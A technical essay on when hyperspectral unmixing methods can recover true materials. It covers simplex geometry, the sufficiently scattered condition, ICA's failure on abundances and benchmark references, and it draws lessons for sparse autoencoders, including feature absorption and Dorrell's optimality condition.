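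Such a map also does not give abundances. *Hyperspectral Unmixing Based on Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) has no true abundance maps for Cuprite, so it compares its results with an image of the scene. *An Augmented Linear Mixing Model to Address Spectral Variability for Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2018) uses a map from Tetracorder, a later spectrum-matching program, but calls it the "so-called ground truth" and scores only four minerals. Researchers also disagree about whether the crop contains 10, 12 or 14 endmembers.

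*Hyperspectral Unmixing via Turbo Bilinear Approximate Message Passing* (2015) reports median angles of about 6° to 16° between extracted and library spectra for kaolinite and alunite, depending on the mineral and the method. Part of the gap may come from the reference, since the library spectra were measured in a laboratory and nobody knows exactly which materials are in the scene. These angles correspond to cosines of 0.96 to 0.99, which would meet even the psychologists' strictest cut-off. But different varieties of kaolinite also have very similar spectra, so a high cosine does not show which variety a component represents.

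### Corners of a simplex

If abundances are non-negative and sum to one, every pixel is a weighted average of the endmember spectra. With two endmembers, these averages fill the line segment between them, where the soil and grass pixels lie. Three endmembers give a triangle, four give a tetrahedron, and the general shape is called a simplex. Twelve endmembers would confine the Cuprite pixels, apart from noise and nonlinear effects, to an 11-dimensional simplex in 188-dimensional space.

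A pixel that contains only one mineral sits at a corner. If every mineral has such a pixel, the analyst only has to find the corners of a cloud of points. The N-FINDR algorithm looks for them by volume:

1. Reduce the data to N − 1 dimensions, where N is the number of endmembers.
2. Pick N pixels at random and compute the volume of the simplex that they span.
3. Replace one of these pixels with another, and keep the change if the volume grows.
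4. Continue until no replacement increases the volume.

This works because, with the other corners held fixed, the volume is proportional to the remaining corner's distance from the opposite face, and that distance is always largest at a corner of the data.

Vertex component analysis finds pure pixels without computing volumes. It chooses a direction and takes the pixel furthest along it. It then chooses a new direction at right angles to all the spectra found so far, and repeats until it has N pixels. The furthest point of a simplex in any direction is a corner, so each step finds a new pure pixel if one exists. *Enhancing hyperspectral image unmixing with spatial correlations* (2010) applied this method to the Cuprite crop with N = 14 and matched the sixth spectrum to montmorillonite in the USGS library.

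Both algorithms return N pixels whether or not any of them is pure. If every pixel is a mixture, they present mixtures as minerals.

In matrix factorization theory, the pure-pixel assumption is called separability. A code is separable if, for each component, at least one sample contains that component alone. David Donoho and Victoria Stodden used this condition in 2003 in one of the first uniqueness proofs for non-negative factorization. Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2017) point out in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that the early proofs also required certain entries of the components to be zero, which is unrealistic for reflectance spectra. Later pure-pixel methods dropped that requirement.

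### Scenes without pure pixels

In the 1990s, Craig proposed looking for the smallest simplex that encloses all the pixels, instead of the largest simplex with pixels at its corners. This can recover materials that never appear alone.

Suppose a scene has three materials, and every pixel mixes two of them in a ratio of 70 to 30. If all six combinations occur, the pixels outline the triangle whose corners are the three pure spectra, but with those corners cut off. The full triangle is the smallest one that encloses the pixels, so Craig's method finds all three spectra.

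If the ratio is 60 to 40, the method fails because an upside-down triangle with 64% of the true triangle's area also encloses all the pixels. Its corners are three false materials, each equal to 60% of one real material plus 60% of another minus 20% of the third. Every run that finds the smallest triangle returns the same false materials.

The two triangles are equally large when the ratio is two to one, because the circle inscribed in the true triangle extends towards each corner to the point where one material makes up two thirds of the mixture. To recover the true triangle, the data must extend beyond this circle near every corner.

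The sufficiently scattered condition makes this precise. The outline of the data (their convex hull) must contain the whole inscribed circle, and no other triangle of the same size may enclose the data. The second part rules out the two-to-one case, where the outline is a regular hexagon that touches the circle on all six sides. With r components, a sphere takes the place of the circle. Its centre is the even mixture of all the components, and its squared radius is 1/(r − 1) − 1/r. For codes that need not sum to one, the main requirement is

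{x : x₁ + … + x_r ≥ √(r − 1) · ‖x‖} ⊆ cone(H),

where cone(H) contains every sum of the samples' codes with non-negative multipliers.

The inscribed circle touches all three sides of the triangle, so the data must touch them too. A pixel on a side lacks one material. In general, each component must be absent from at least r − 1 samples. The condition therefore requires samples that lack particular components, instead of pure samples.

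Under the minimum-volume theorem, the smallest enclosing simplex is unique and its corners are the true components if the code is sufficiently scattered and the components are linearly independent. The theorem assumes noise-free data and a known number of components, but the spectra need not contain any zeros. Fu and colleagues regard this result as settling Craig's conjecture.

They also prove a version in which the weights of each component sum to one across the samples, while the weights within a sample can have any sum. The proof is short:

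- Any rival solution replaces the true weights with mixtures of themselves. A square matrix A holds the mixing coefficients, and the normalisation forces each column of A to sum to one.
- The new weights must be non-negative on every sample. If the true code is sufficiently scattered, this is possible only if the length of each column is at most its sum, which is one.
- The determinant of a matrix is at most the product of its column lengths, so |det A| ≤ 1.
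- The rival's volume is the true volume divided by |det A|, so it cannot be smaller. It is equal only if A merely reorders the components.

#### How pure the pixels have to be

Lin, Ma and colleagues (2014) express the requirement as a purity threshold in *Identifiability of the Simplex Volume Minimization Criterion for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing*. They define a pixel's purity as the length of its abundance vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared abundances. A pure pixel has purity 1, and an even mixture of all N materials has purity 1/√N.

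With three or more materials, the minimum-volume method can succeed only if the purest pixel's purity exceeds 1/√(N − 1), the purity of an even mixture of N − 1 materials. This is not sufficient, because the purest pixels may all lie near the same corner. Lin and colleagues therefore define uniform purity as the largest r for which every possible mixture with purity up to r lies inside the outline of the data. If the uniform purity exceeds 1/√(N − 1), the method recovers the true endmembers.

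| Three-material scene | Purest pixel | Uniform purity | Threshold | Smallest triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-to-40 mixtures | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.71 | wrong |
| 70-to-30 mixtures | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | correct |

For twelve materials, the threshold falls to 0.30. The outline must still contain the equal mixture of any eleven materials, so for each material the scene needs some pixels without that material.

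With two materials, the condition is the same as having a pure sample of each. The simplex is a line segment, and its inscribed sphere is the whole segment. The smallest segment that encloses the data ends at the purest sample of each material, so its ends are the true components only if both samples are pure. This is why the minimum-volume criterion gave the wrong answer for the two overlapping chemicals.

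### Checking the condition on real scenes

The condition applies to the true abundances, which the analyst does not know. Even for a given code, checking the condition is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Gillis and Luce (2024), in *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software*, start with a simpler test that a code must pass to meet the condition. For each component, the even mixture of all the others must lie inside the outline of the data.

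If the code passes, they consider all vectors x whose entries sum to one and whose inner product with every sample's code is non-negative. The code is sufficiently scattered if none of these vectors is longer than 1 and the only ones of length 1 have a single non-zero entry. Finding the longest vector is hard because there can be many local maxima. Gillis and Luce used Gurobi, a commercial solver that divides the search region into smaller and smaller pieces and rules them out. They first fitted minimum-volume models to five well-known scenes, which do not include Cuprite, and then tested the fitted abundances:

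| Scene | Materials | Passes the simpler test | Sufficiently scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samson | 3 | no | no |
| Terrain | 4 | yes | no |
| Jasper Ridge | 4 | yes | yes |
| Urban | 6 | yes | yes |
| San Diego airport | 7 | yes | yes |

Each check took less than 15 seconds. A positive result means the fitted components are the unique minimum-volume solution for the model's own noise-free reconstruction of the image. It does not prove they match the materials on the ground, since the abundances come from the same fit. In tests on artificial data with 20 components, 200 samples and 6 to 12 active components per sample, every run reached the five-minute limit without an answer, so checking an SAE with thousands of latents this way is unrealistic.

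### What noise does

When data only just satisfy the condition, the result is sensitive to noise. In the 70-to-30 scene, the upside-down triangle is 21% larger than the true one. At 67 to 33, it is only 2% larger, and a small error in a few pixels could make it the smaller of the two.

*Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (Barbarino, Gillis and Saha, 2025) proves that the method tolerates some noise if the data extend beyond the sphere by a margin. If no sample is off by more than ε, the error in the components is at most proportional to √ε, or to ε with pure samples. The noise the theorem allows shrinks to zero as the margin disappears. It also includes a factor of r^(−9/2), where r is the number of components, so doubling r cuts the allowed noise about 23-fold if everything else stays the same. These are worst-case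 guarantees, and the method may tolerate more noise on real data.

With noisy data, the analyst must also decide how much misfit to accept in return for a smaller volume. *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Vu Thanh and Gillis, 2026) shows how this trade-off can distort a component. The Samson scene contains soil, trees and water. Water reflects little light, so a program can shrink its spectrum, and with it the volume, while hardly worsening the fit. In the paper's example, the fitted water spectrum was zero in 24 of 156 bands, although the true spectrum has no zeros. On another scene, Moffett, a strong volume penalty removed one component entirely. Components that contribute least to the reconstruction are most at risk from such a penalty.

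Vu Thanh and Gillis study maximising the volume of the abundances instead. Without noise, this is equivalent to minimising the volume of the components, because any change that shrinks the components stretches the abundances by the same factor. With noise, a strong maximum-volume penalty favours solutions that assign each pixel to a single material, with equally many pixels per material. On the Samson image, the method wrongly assigned dark, shadowed pixels to water. A normalised variant allows the number of pixels per material to differ.

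### What would count as a pure sample in a network?

In a network, a pure sample would be an input on which only one feature is active, so that the activation is a multiple of that feature's direction plus a constant offset. Such inputs are probably rare in language models. A word in the middle of a sentence has a language, a grammatical role and a topic, and the model may represent all of these at once. Typical SAEs have 30 to 90 active latents per token, but this count doesn't establish whether pure inputs are rare, because researchers choose the sparsity level. Researchers also have no way to test whether an activation is pure, as geologists can with a rock in a laboratory.

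A weaker kind of purity may be more realistic. If most of the components are already known, subtracting their contributions may leave a single unknown feature. Gerasimov and colleagues used this to partly recover the twenty features in a plane, but only on artificial data.

The theorems do not carry over, mainly because they require linearly independent components, which an overcomplete dictionary cannot have. Pure samples would still reveal part of such a dictionary. For example, if four components lie at the corners of a square in two dimensions, pure samples would show where they are. But the centre of the square is the average of either pair of opposite corners, so its code is ambiguous. A fifth component inside the square would look like a mixture of the other four.

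SAE codes also do not sum to one, because they represent strengths instead of shares of a pixel, so the data fill a cone instead of a simplex. When spectra are non-negative, analysts can get back to a simplex by dividing each sample by its total. This does not work for activations, which have positive and negative entries that can sum to zero.

Fu and colleagues' version of the theorem avoids this problem because it does not require the weights in each sample to sum to one. But the code must then be sufficiently scattered after each component's weights are rescaled to the same total. Vu Thanh and Gillis warn that this rescaling often destroys identifiability when some components are much more common than others. In a language model, a feature for nouns would be active far more often than one for Supreme Court citations.

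### Tying the dictionary to the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, used the geometry of simplex methods to make SAEs more stable. They require every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activations, which keeps it inside the convex hull of the data. Because a data set can contain hundreds of millions of activations, they first summarise it with 32,000 cluster centres. In the relaxed version, a direction is

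d = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ + λ, with wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1,

where the cⱼ are the cluster centres and λ is a small correction of limited length. Training adjusts the weights and the correction but leaves the centres fixed.

They tested the method on image models, including DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled pictures. They trained each model four times and measured stability as the average cosine similarity between paired directions. The results for DINOv2 with 2,000 latents were:

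| Method | Explained variance | Stability | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE with L1 penalty | 0.839 | 0.710 | 86.8 |
| TopK SAE | 0.895 | 0.542 | 141.6 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.899 | 0.539 | 128.0 |
| Convex non-negative factorization | 0.555 | 0.933 | 6.7 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.893 | 0.927 | 5.9 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE is thus about as stable as the older factorization method and fits about as well as a TopK SAE. But a stability score this high could have several causes other than recovery of the model's true features.

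The directions are more crowded than in other SAEs. The stable rank is the total squared length of the dictionary divided by the largest amount that lies along any single direction. A value of 5.9 means 17% of the total lies along one direction, compared with 0.7% for the TopK SAE. Crowded directions are easier to match between runs, even if they represent different things. Fel and colleagues interpret the low rank as a sign of useful structure.

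The runs may also have started from the same dictionary. The published code starts each latent at its own cluster centre, and the experiments may have done this with the same centres for every seed. Training TopK SAEs from those same centres would show how much of the stability comes from the shared start.

The constraint can also exclude the correct solution. In the 70-to-30 scene, the true materials lie outside the convex hull of the pixels, so a dictionary confined to the hull could not contain them. Using cluster centres, which are averages, moves the available directions even further from the corners. Fel and colleagues tried several ways of selecting extreme or unusual activations, but cluster centres worked best. The small correction λ may or may not be enough to reach a feature that never appears alone.

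Their theoretical stability bound does not help either. Even when the data are identical, it allows two dictionaries to differ by as much as 2√k times the size of the data matrix, where k is the number of latents. No two dictionaries of this kind can differ by more than that, so the bound gives no information about whether they are similar.

A test with known answers gives better evidence. Fel and colleagues made twelve sets of image collages, each collage containing four objects from a list of 9 to 20, and checked whether each object had a latent that could indicate when it was present. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for the TopK SAE. A detector that always output "absent" would score 56% with 9 objects and 80% with 20, so the TopK result is weaker than it sounds and the improvement is substantial. But the dictionaries had exactly one latent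 per object, so the test did not cover the overcomplete case.

### Activations as sums of several mixtures

A single simplex may be the wrong shape for activations. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) proposes that each activation is a sum of several mixtures. An image patch might combine one mixture of animal types, one of positions and one of depths. The weights within each mixture are non-negative and sum to one, and only a few of the possible mixtures contribute to each patch. The possible values of one mixture form a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are reference points called archetypes. The paper proposes that the activation space is the Minkowski sum of these polytopes, which is the set of all points made by adding together one point from each.

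Under the Minkowski proposal, a concept is a point or a region around it, rather than a direction along which an activation can move indefinitely, as in the usual linear picture. Pushing an activation towards "rabbit" should therefore stop having the intended effect once the activation arrives there.

The main theoretical argument comes from attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. Each attention head computes a weighted average of vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to one, and the model adds the heads' outputs, so the result is exactly a sum of mixtures. However, the proposal requires a fixed set of archetypes, and the vectors that a head averages depend on the input, so the polytopes change from image to image. A layer also adds this output to the earlier activations and applies further nonlinear steps.

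The experiments on DINOv2 are suggestive at most, and Fel and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They found that ten archetypes per image reconstructed its patches better than an SAE did. But they chose those ten separately for each image, while the SAE used one dictionary of 32,000 latents for all images, with about eight active per patch.

They also found that a straight line between two activations quickly moves away from the data, while a path through neighbouring activations stays close. The path stays close largely because it runs through real data points. The straight line's departure from the data is a problem for the simplest form of the proposal, because a sum of convex shapes is convex and so contains every straight line between its points. The result is still compatible with the proposal if different patches use different subsets of the mixtures, or if real activations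 fill only part of the sum.

Even if the proposal is correct, the activations do not determine the individual mixtures. Fel and colleagues show this with a rectangle, which is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical line segment. The horizontal segment is itself the sum of two shorter ones, whose lengths can be in any proportion, so the rectangle has infinitely many decompositions.

A regular hexagon is more seriously ambiguous. It is the sum of two equal triangles, one upright and one upside down, but also the sum of three line segments. One researcher could therefore report two concepts with three archetypes each, while another could report three concepts with two archetypes each, and both would describe the same set of activations.

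The positions of the archetypes are not fixed either, because moving one polytope by any vector and another by the opposite vector leaves their sum unchanged. This is a substantial loss, since the proposal identifies concepts with points.

The paper's general proof subtracts one shape's support function, which records how far the shape extends in each direction, from that of the whole. It then wrongly assumes that the remainder always describes another convex shape. A triangle, for example, can be split only into smaller copies of itself. The rectangle still proves that decompositions are not unique in general.

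Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and activations from earlier layers to recover the separate mixtures. For a single attention block, this would directly provide the averaging weights, which cannot be determined from the final activations alone.

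## A method that assumed independent materials

Minimum-volume methods recover materials from the outline of the data. Independent component analysis (ICA) instead assumes that the components are statistically independent, meaning that the amount of one in a sample gives no information about the amounts of the others. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) presented ICA as an extension of principal component analysis, which only requires the components to be uncorrelated. *An introduction to independent component analysis* (De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle) explains that assuming independence removes the rotational freedom that remains when components are only required to be uncorrelated.

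### Why independence fixes the components

In this model, r² − r free numbers determine the mixing. Requiring every pair of components to be uncorrelated removes half of them, and the remaining half describe a rotation.

Suppose two sources vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1, so the samples fill a square. If we rotate the axes by 45°, the new coordinates are still uncorrelated. But when one coordinate reaches its maximum, the other must be zero, so they are not independent. An algorithm can therefore find the original axes by searching for the rotation that makes the coordinates least dependent on each other.

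The search fails for two Gaussian sources of equal variance, which form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Comon's theorem says that if the sources are independent and at most one is Gaussian, the data determine the mixing matrix up to the order and scale of its columns. *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* gives a simpler proof. The theorem covers only cases with at least as many measurements per sample as sources. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) shows exactly when the mixing matrix is identifiable with more sources than measurements.

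### Abundances cannot be independent

Remote-sensing researchers applied ICA to hyperspectral images by treating the materials' abundances as sources and the bands as measurements. The Cuprite scene has 188 bands and only about a dozen materials, so it has more than enough measurements for ICA. But the abundances in each pixel add up to one, so a pixel with more soil must have less of something else. This violates ICA's assumption that the sources are independent.

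To see how strong this dependence is, suppose p materials are exchangeable, so that all abundances have the same variance σ² and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The sum of the abundances never changes, so its variance is zero:

pσ² + p(p − 1)ρσ² = 0, which gives ρ = −1/(p − 1).

The correlation is −0.5 for three materials and −0.09 for twelve. If the materials are not exchangeable, the correlations differ, but each material whose abundance varies must still correlate negatively with at least one other.

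A correlation is also the cosine of the angle between two abundance maps once we subtract their means. The maps of three exchangeable materials are therefore 120° apart, whereas ICA returns maps at right angles. Without noise, it can get at most one of the three right. If it finds the correct map for soil in a scene of soil, trees and water, its other component is

d = trees − water.

This component, d = trees − water, is positive where trees dominate and negative where water does. The fit is still perfect, because trees = (1 − soil + d)/2 and water = (1 − soil − d)/2. The spectrum that goes with d is half the difference between the tree and water spectra. An analyst might notice the problem if that spectrum contained negative reflectances, but could not detect it from the reconstruction error.

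With twelve exchangeable materials, the true maps are about 95° apart, so right angles are a better approximation. But twelve maps that sum to one span only eleven dimensions after we subtract their means, so ICA still cannot recover them all.

Nascimento and Bioucas-Dias (2005), in *Does independent component analysis play a role in unmixing hyperspectral data?*, tested how much violating the independence assumption matters. They applied ICA to simulated and real mixtures by minimising the mutual information between components, a measure of dependence that is zero only for independent variables. They also tested independent factor analysis, a version of ICA that allows for noise. Both methods became more accurate with more endmembers, less noise and more variation in each material's spectrum, but they always got some endmembers wrong.

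The effect of more endmembers agrees with the formula for ρ. Variation in the spectra can help because it loosens the constraint on the sum. For example, suppose all mixtures of three materials are equally common, and each material's brightness varies independently from pixel to pixel with a standard deviation of 20%. The correlation between any two materials' brightness-weighted amounts then weakens from −0.5 to −0.45.

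#### A reply with a modified method

In *Deep Deterministic Independent Component Analysis for Hyperspectral Unmixing*, Li, Yu and Príncipe (2022) tried to refute the 2005 conclusion. They trained a neural network to make its outputs as independent as possible, with a final softmax step that forces the outputs to be positive and sum to one. They repeated the training from 1,000 random starts and clustered the results. The table gives the average root-mean-square error of the abundances for their method, two standard ICA programs and a minimum-volume method. The last row gives the largest possible error from assigning every pixel equal shares of all materials.

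| Method | Samson (3 materials) | Urban (5 materials) |
|---|---|---|
| FastICA | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Infomax | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Minimum-volume factorization | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Equal shares in every pixel | at most 0.47 | at most 0.40 |

These results support the original criticism of standard ICA. On Urban, Infomax did no better than equal shares, though some of its error may come from rescaling the outputs, because ICA does not fix their scale. The new method did much better, but only after Li and colleagues had built the violated constraint into it. On Urban it also needed ten outputs for five materials; with five, its error was 0.25, worse than the minimum-volume method's.

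Other researchers have dropped the independence assumption. *Identifiability-Guaranteed Simplex-Structured Post-Nonlinear Mixture Learning via Autoencoder* (Lyu and Fu, 2021) uses the sum-to-one constraint to identify components, even when each sensor distorts its signal in an unknown way. Comon's theorem is correct but does not apply to abundances.

### The assumptions in a sparsity penalty

An SAE also makes assumptions about its components, though less obvious ones. Its L1 penalty equals, up to a constant, the negative log-probability of a code whose entries are independent exponential variables. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that the loss is also a sum over tokens, so it treats the codes of successive tokens as independent draws from one distribution. Shuffling a text's tokens after the language model has processed them would not change this loss.

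Real activations depend on their position and context. Lubana and colleagues found that the number of dimensions needed to describe them grows steadily through a text, and that up to 80% of an activation's variance lies in the space spanned by the previous 500 activations, although that many vectors would capture some of the variance by chance.

Mistakenly assuming that the latents are independent does not force them to be, because the reconstruction term can outweigh the penalty. The practical question is which sets of latents the loss can favour.

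### Dorrell's condition on optimal latents

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, answers part of this question for the L1 objective. Training minimises the average over tokens of

‖x − Dz − b‖² + 2λ(z₁ + z₂ + …),

where the weights z are non-negative, every dictionary direction has length one and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dorrell lets each code take its best possible value, instead of the value that an encoder predicts.

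At an optimum, no small change can lower the loss. Dorrell considers changes that mix the activations of different latents, and derives a condition that every latent d must satisfy:

1. Take all tokens on which latent d is inactive.
2. For each of these tokens, list the weights of the other latents, dividing each weight by that latent's mean over all tokens.
3. Treat each list as a point and form the convex hull of these points.
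4. The hull must contain the point whose entries are 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between latent d and each other latent.

For a single pair of latents, d and j, the main requirement is

1 − cos θ ≤ (largest weight of j while d is inactive) / (mean weight of j).

There is also a lower limit, but it is zero if both latents are inactive on some token, so it usually has no effect.

#### Why a strict parent and child cannot both survive

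Suppose 20 of 100 tokens refer to dogs, and 5 of those refer to labradors. The model represents "dog" and "labrador" by two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. The table compares the correct code with one in which the labrador latent also encodes part of what the dog latent should encode. It omits the slight shrinkage of weights that the penalty causes.

| | Correct code | Absorbed code |
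|---|---|---|
| 15 other dog tokens | dog: 1 | dog except labrador: 1 |
| 5 labrador tokens | dog: 1, labrador: 1 | labrador: 1.41 |
| Sum of all weights | 25 | 22.1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

In the absorbed code, the labrador latent points halfway between the two original directions, so that latent alone can reconstruct a labrador token. An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce this code by computing "dog minus labrador" for one latent and "labrador" for the other.

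The correct code violates the pairwise condition. The labrador latent never rises above zero while the dog latent is inactive, so the right-hand side is 0. The left-hand side is 1 because the directions are at right angles. The condition would fail at any other angle too, unless the two directions were identical. In the absorbed code, the left-hand side is 0.29, and the right-hand side is 20 with the dog latent as d and 6.7 with the labrador latent as d.

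As in the *short* example, tilting the child's direction even slightly towards the parent's lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction. No other token changes, because labradors never occur without dogs. If some did, the tilted direction would add unwanted "dog" to those tokens, and non-negative weights could not subtract it.

This mixing is called feature absorption. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an SAE learns "animal-except-dog" and "dog".

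Feature splitting follows from the same condition. Suppose the other 15 dogs are all poodles, and poodles have their own direction. Three latents for dogs, labradors and poodles would have a total weight of 40. Two latents, "labrador and dog" and "poodle and dog", would have a total weight of only 28.3, but neither represents dogs in general. Dorrell regards absorption as splitting with a leftover category, such as "dogs of no listed breed". So if there is no general dog latent, that is not evidence that the model lacks the concept.

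Dorrell derived the condition for an L1 penalty. A TopK SAE has a similar incentive, since absorption reduces the number of active latents on a labrador token from two to one, which frees a place for another latent. But a partial tilt wouldn't free a place, because both latents would still be active.

A stronger penalty can have the opposite effect and remove the children. *HiPACE* (2026) compares the cost of one shared parent latent with that of separate latents for k active children, and finds that they are equal at a penalty of

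λ = α²k/(k − 1),

where α is the size of the part specific to each child. This matches a simple count. Dropping k specific parts adds kα² to the squared error and saves k − 1 latents. For two children with α = 0.5, the shared latent is cheaper once the penalty exceeds 0.5. *HiPACE* calls this outcome absorption too, although here the parent replaces the children.

#### Which features can survive

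Features satisfy the condition most easily if the others can still reach their full range when one is off. This requirement is weaker than independence. Two features can occur together 90% of the time and still meet it, provided that each sometimes reaches full strength without the other.

Mutually exclusive categories are also stable at right angles, as long as some tokens belong to none of them. If every token belongs to a category, the category weights always sum to one, as abundances do, and Dorrell proves that the categories are then not stable at right angles.

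An SAE can adapt to this better than ICA. Suppose an image has equal numbers of pure soil, tree and water pixels, and the three spectra have length one and are at right angles to each other. If the offset b moves from zero to the average spectrum, the sum of weights per pixel falls from 1 to 0.82. The three latent directions are then 120° apart and satisfy the condition. Each latent still responds to the correct material, but its direction is that material's spectrum minus the average.

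### Testing the condition on GPT-2

Dorrell tested an L1 SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small using web text. About 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of the test tokens. None of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition on the training distribution.

This is weak evidence that the SAE is close to an optimum, because one exceptional token can make a pair pass. In the dog example, a single labrador token without the dog feature would raise the right-hand side from 0 to 20. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient, so a pair that passes may still be unstable.

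Dorrell then applied the same SAE to other layers:

| Layer | Unexplained variance | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 146 |
| 6 | 47% | 22 |
| 7 | 30% | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 14% | 0 |
| 9 | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 138% | 3 |

Here the reconstruction error was the more sensitive warning. It had roughly doubled at layers 7 and 9, where no pair violated the condition.

Layer 8 activations from other texts showed no pairwise violations on English Wikipedia, but some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One latent in the French case normally responds to foreign words in English text, such as "Le Monde Diplomatique". On French Wikipedia it is active so often that its active tokens include every token on which a latent for words like "as" is active.

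In Python code, a latent for islands and beaches was active only where a latent for stray spaces was active. On web text, the two were never active together. A researcher who looked only at the code could wrongly conclude that the model treats islands as a kind of stray space. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier methods for inferring hierarchies from this kind of overlap alone. Its SAE also requires a link between parent and child in the reconstruction.

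### What each type of SAE can isolate

Dorrell's analysis leaves out the encoder, which adds its own assumptions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out, for each type of SAE, the region of activation space in which a latent can be active. It also introduces SpaDE, a new type that compares an activation with learned reference points and gives weight only to the nearest ones.

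| SAE type | Where a latent is active | Concepts it can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | on one side of a flat boundary | those that a flat boundary can separate from everything else |
| TopK | in a group of pyramid-shaped regions | those that differ in angle and need similar numbers of latents |
| SpaDE | near a reference point | those that differ in distance |

They tested these predictions on artificial clusters in two dimensions, each standing for a concept. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 when a latent is active on all of a concept's points and no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most about 0.5 on one that no straight line could separate. TopK did fairly poorly on both clusters, while SpaDE scored 1 on both.

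In another test, five clusters in 128 dimensions varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of directions. The other types of SAE used more latents for clusters that varied in more directions. Lubana and colleagues prove a related result for activations that vary smoothly. If the activations vary locally in at least k directions, an SAE limited to k latents must use different sets of latents for some neighbouring activations, even when its reconstruction error is low.

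The concepts in these experiments are all mutually exclusive, which favours SpaDE, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge. SpaDE's codes also sum to one, a constraint that suits exclusive clusters better than it suits the strengths of a language model's features.

Several latents together can sometimes isolate a concept that no single latent can. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a finite set of examples, a group of ReLU latents can isolate a concept if and only if the convex hull of the concept's examples contains no other examples. If poodles lie between two kinds of labrador, for instance, adding ReLU latents will not isolate the labradors.

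### What a user can check

A researcher can test Dorrell's condition without retraining anything by measuring, for each pair of latents, how often they are active together and how strongly each is active while the other is off. She should take these measurements on the texts where she plans to use the SAE, because the French and Python failures did not appear on the training data. A violation shows that the dictionary is not optimal for those texts.

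Passing the test does not rule out absorption, because training on the loss produces absorbed latents that pass it. In the dog example, the two latents have a cosine of 0.71 but are never active together. This combination suggests absorption but does not prove it. Latents for "Labrador and dog" and "poodle and dog" have a cosine of 0.5 and are also never active together, because no dog is both breeds.

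To find the gap, she needs labelled examples, such as sentences about labradors, on which the supposed dog latent should be active. Reconstruction error cannot reveal the gap because the correct and absorbed codes in the example both reproduce every activation exactly.

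## A town scene with three reference answers for the number of materials

With the methods described so far, an analyst who looks for the smallest simplex around her pixels must first choose how many corners it has. The Urban scene shows how unsettled that number can be, because researchers score their methods on this one image against three reference answers, each with a different number of materials.

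HYDICE, an airborne sensor, recorded the scene at Copperas Cove, Texas, in October 1995. It has 307 × 307 pixels, each covering 2 × 2 metres, and 162 usable bands. *Hyperspectral Unmixing* describes the references:

| Materials | What they are |
|---|---|
| 4 | asphalt road, grass, tree, roof |
| 5 | asphalt, soil, grass, tree, roof |
| 6 | asphalt, soil, grass, tree, first roof type, second roof type or shadow |

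Early papers used four materials, and later ones moved to six as they analysed the scene more closely. The four classes are rough. For example, the asphalt class includes roads, parking areas and a few roofs, according to *Structured Sparse Method for Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2014). The names of the materials also vary. *Polyhedral Unmixing* (2026), which tests nine methods against the six-material version, calls the sixth material metal.

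Labellers made all three reference answers without a ground survey. They picked each material's spectrum by hand, mostly from the image, and used a least-squares program to compute the abundances, because nobody can see whether a pixel contains 30% or 40% grass. They then checked the result against pictures in earlier papers and their own understanding of the scene. *Constrained Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing incorporating Endmember Independence* (2020), which uses the five-material version, describes a labelling procedure that starts by running an algorithm to estimate the number of materials. A reference made this way can't be used to test such algorithms independently.

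The materials can be grouped differently even when their number is fixed. *Multiplicative Errors-in-Variables Models for Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2026) also uses four classes, but merges asphalt with metal and grass with trees. The older four-material version merges asphalt with soil and keeps grass and trees separate.

### What the count does to the scores

*Entropic Descent Archetypal Analysis for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2022) introduces EDAA and compares it with other methods on two of the references. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the abundances, in percentage points. The last row, added for comparison, gives the largest possible error from assigning every pixel equal shares of all materials. The table omits MiSiCNet, whose printed overall error for six materials is inconsistent with its errors for the individual materials.

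| Method | 4 materials | 6 materials |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pixels, then least squares | 25.8 | 21.5 |
| Endnet (a neural network) | 13.5 | 23.1 |
| Minimum-volume factorization | 19.1 | 21.7 |
| Archetypal analysis | 9.8 | 17.7 |
| EDAA | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Equal shares in every pixel | at most 43.3 | at most 37.3 |

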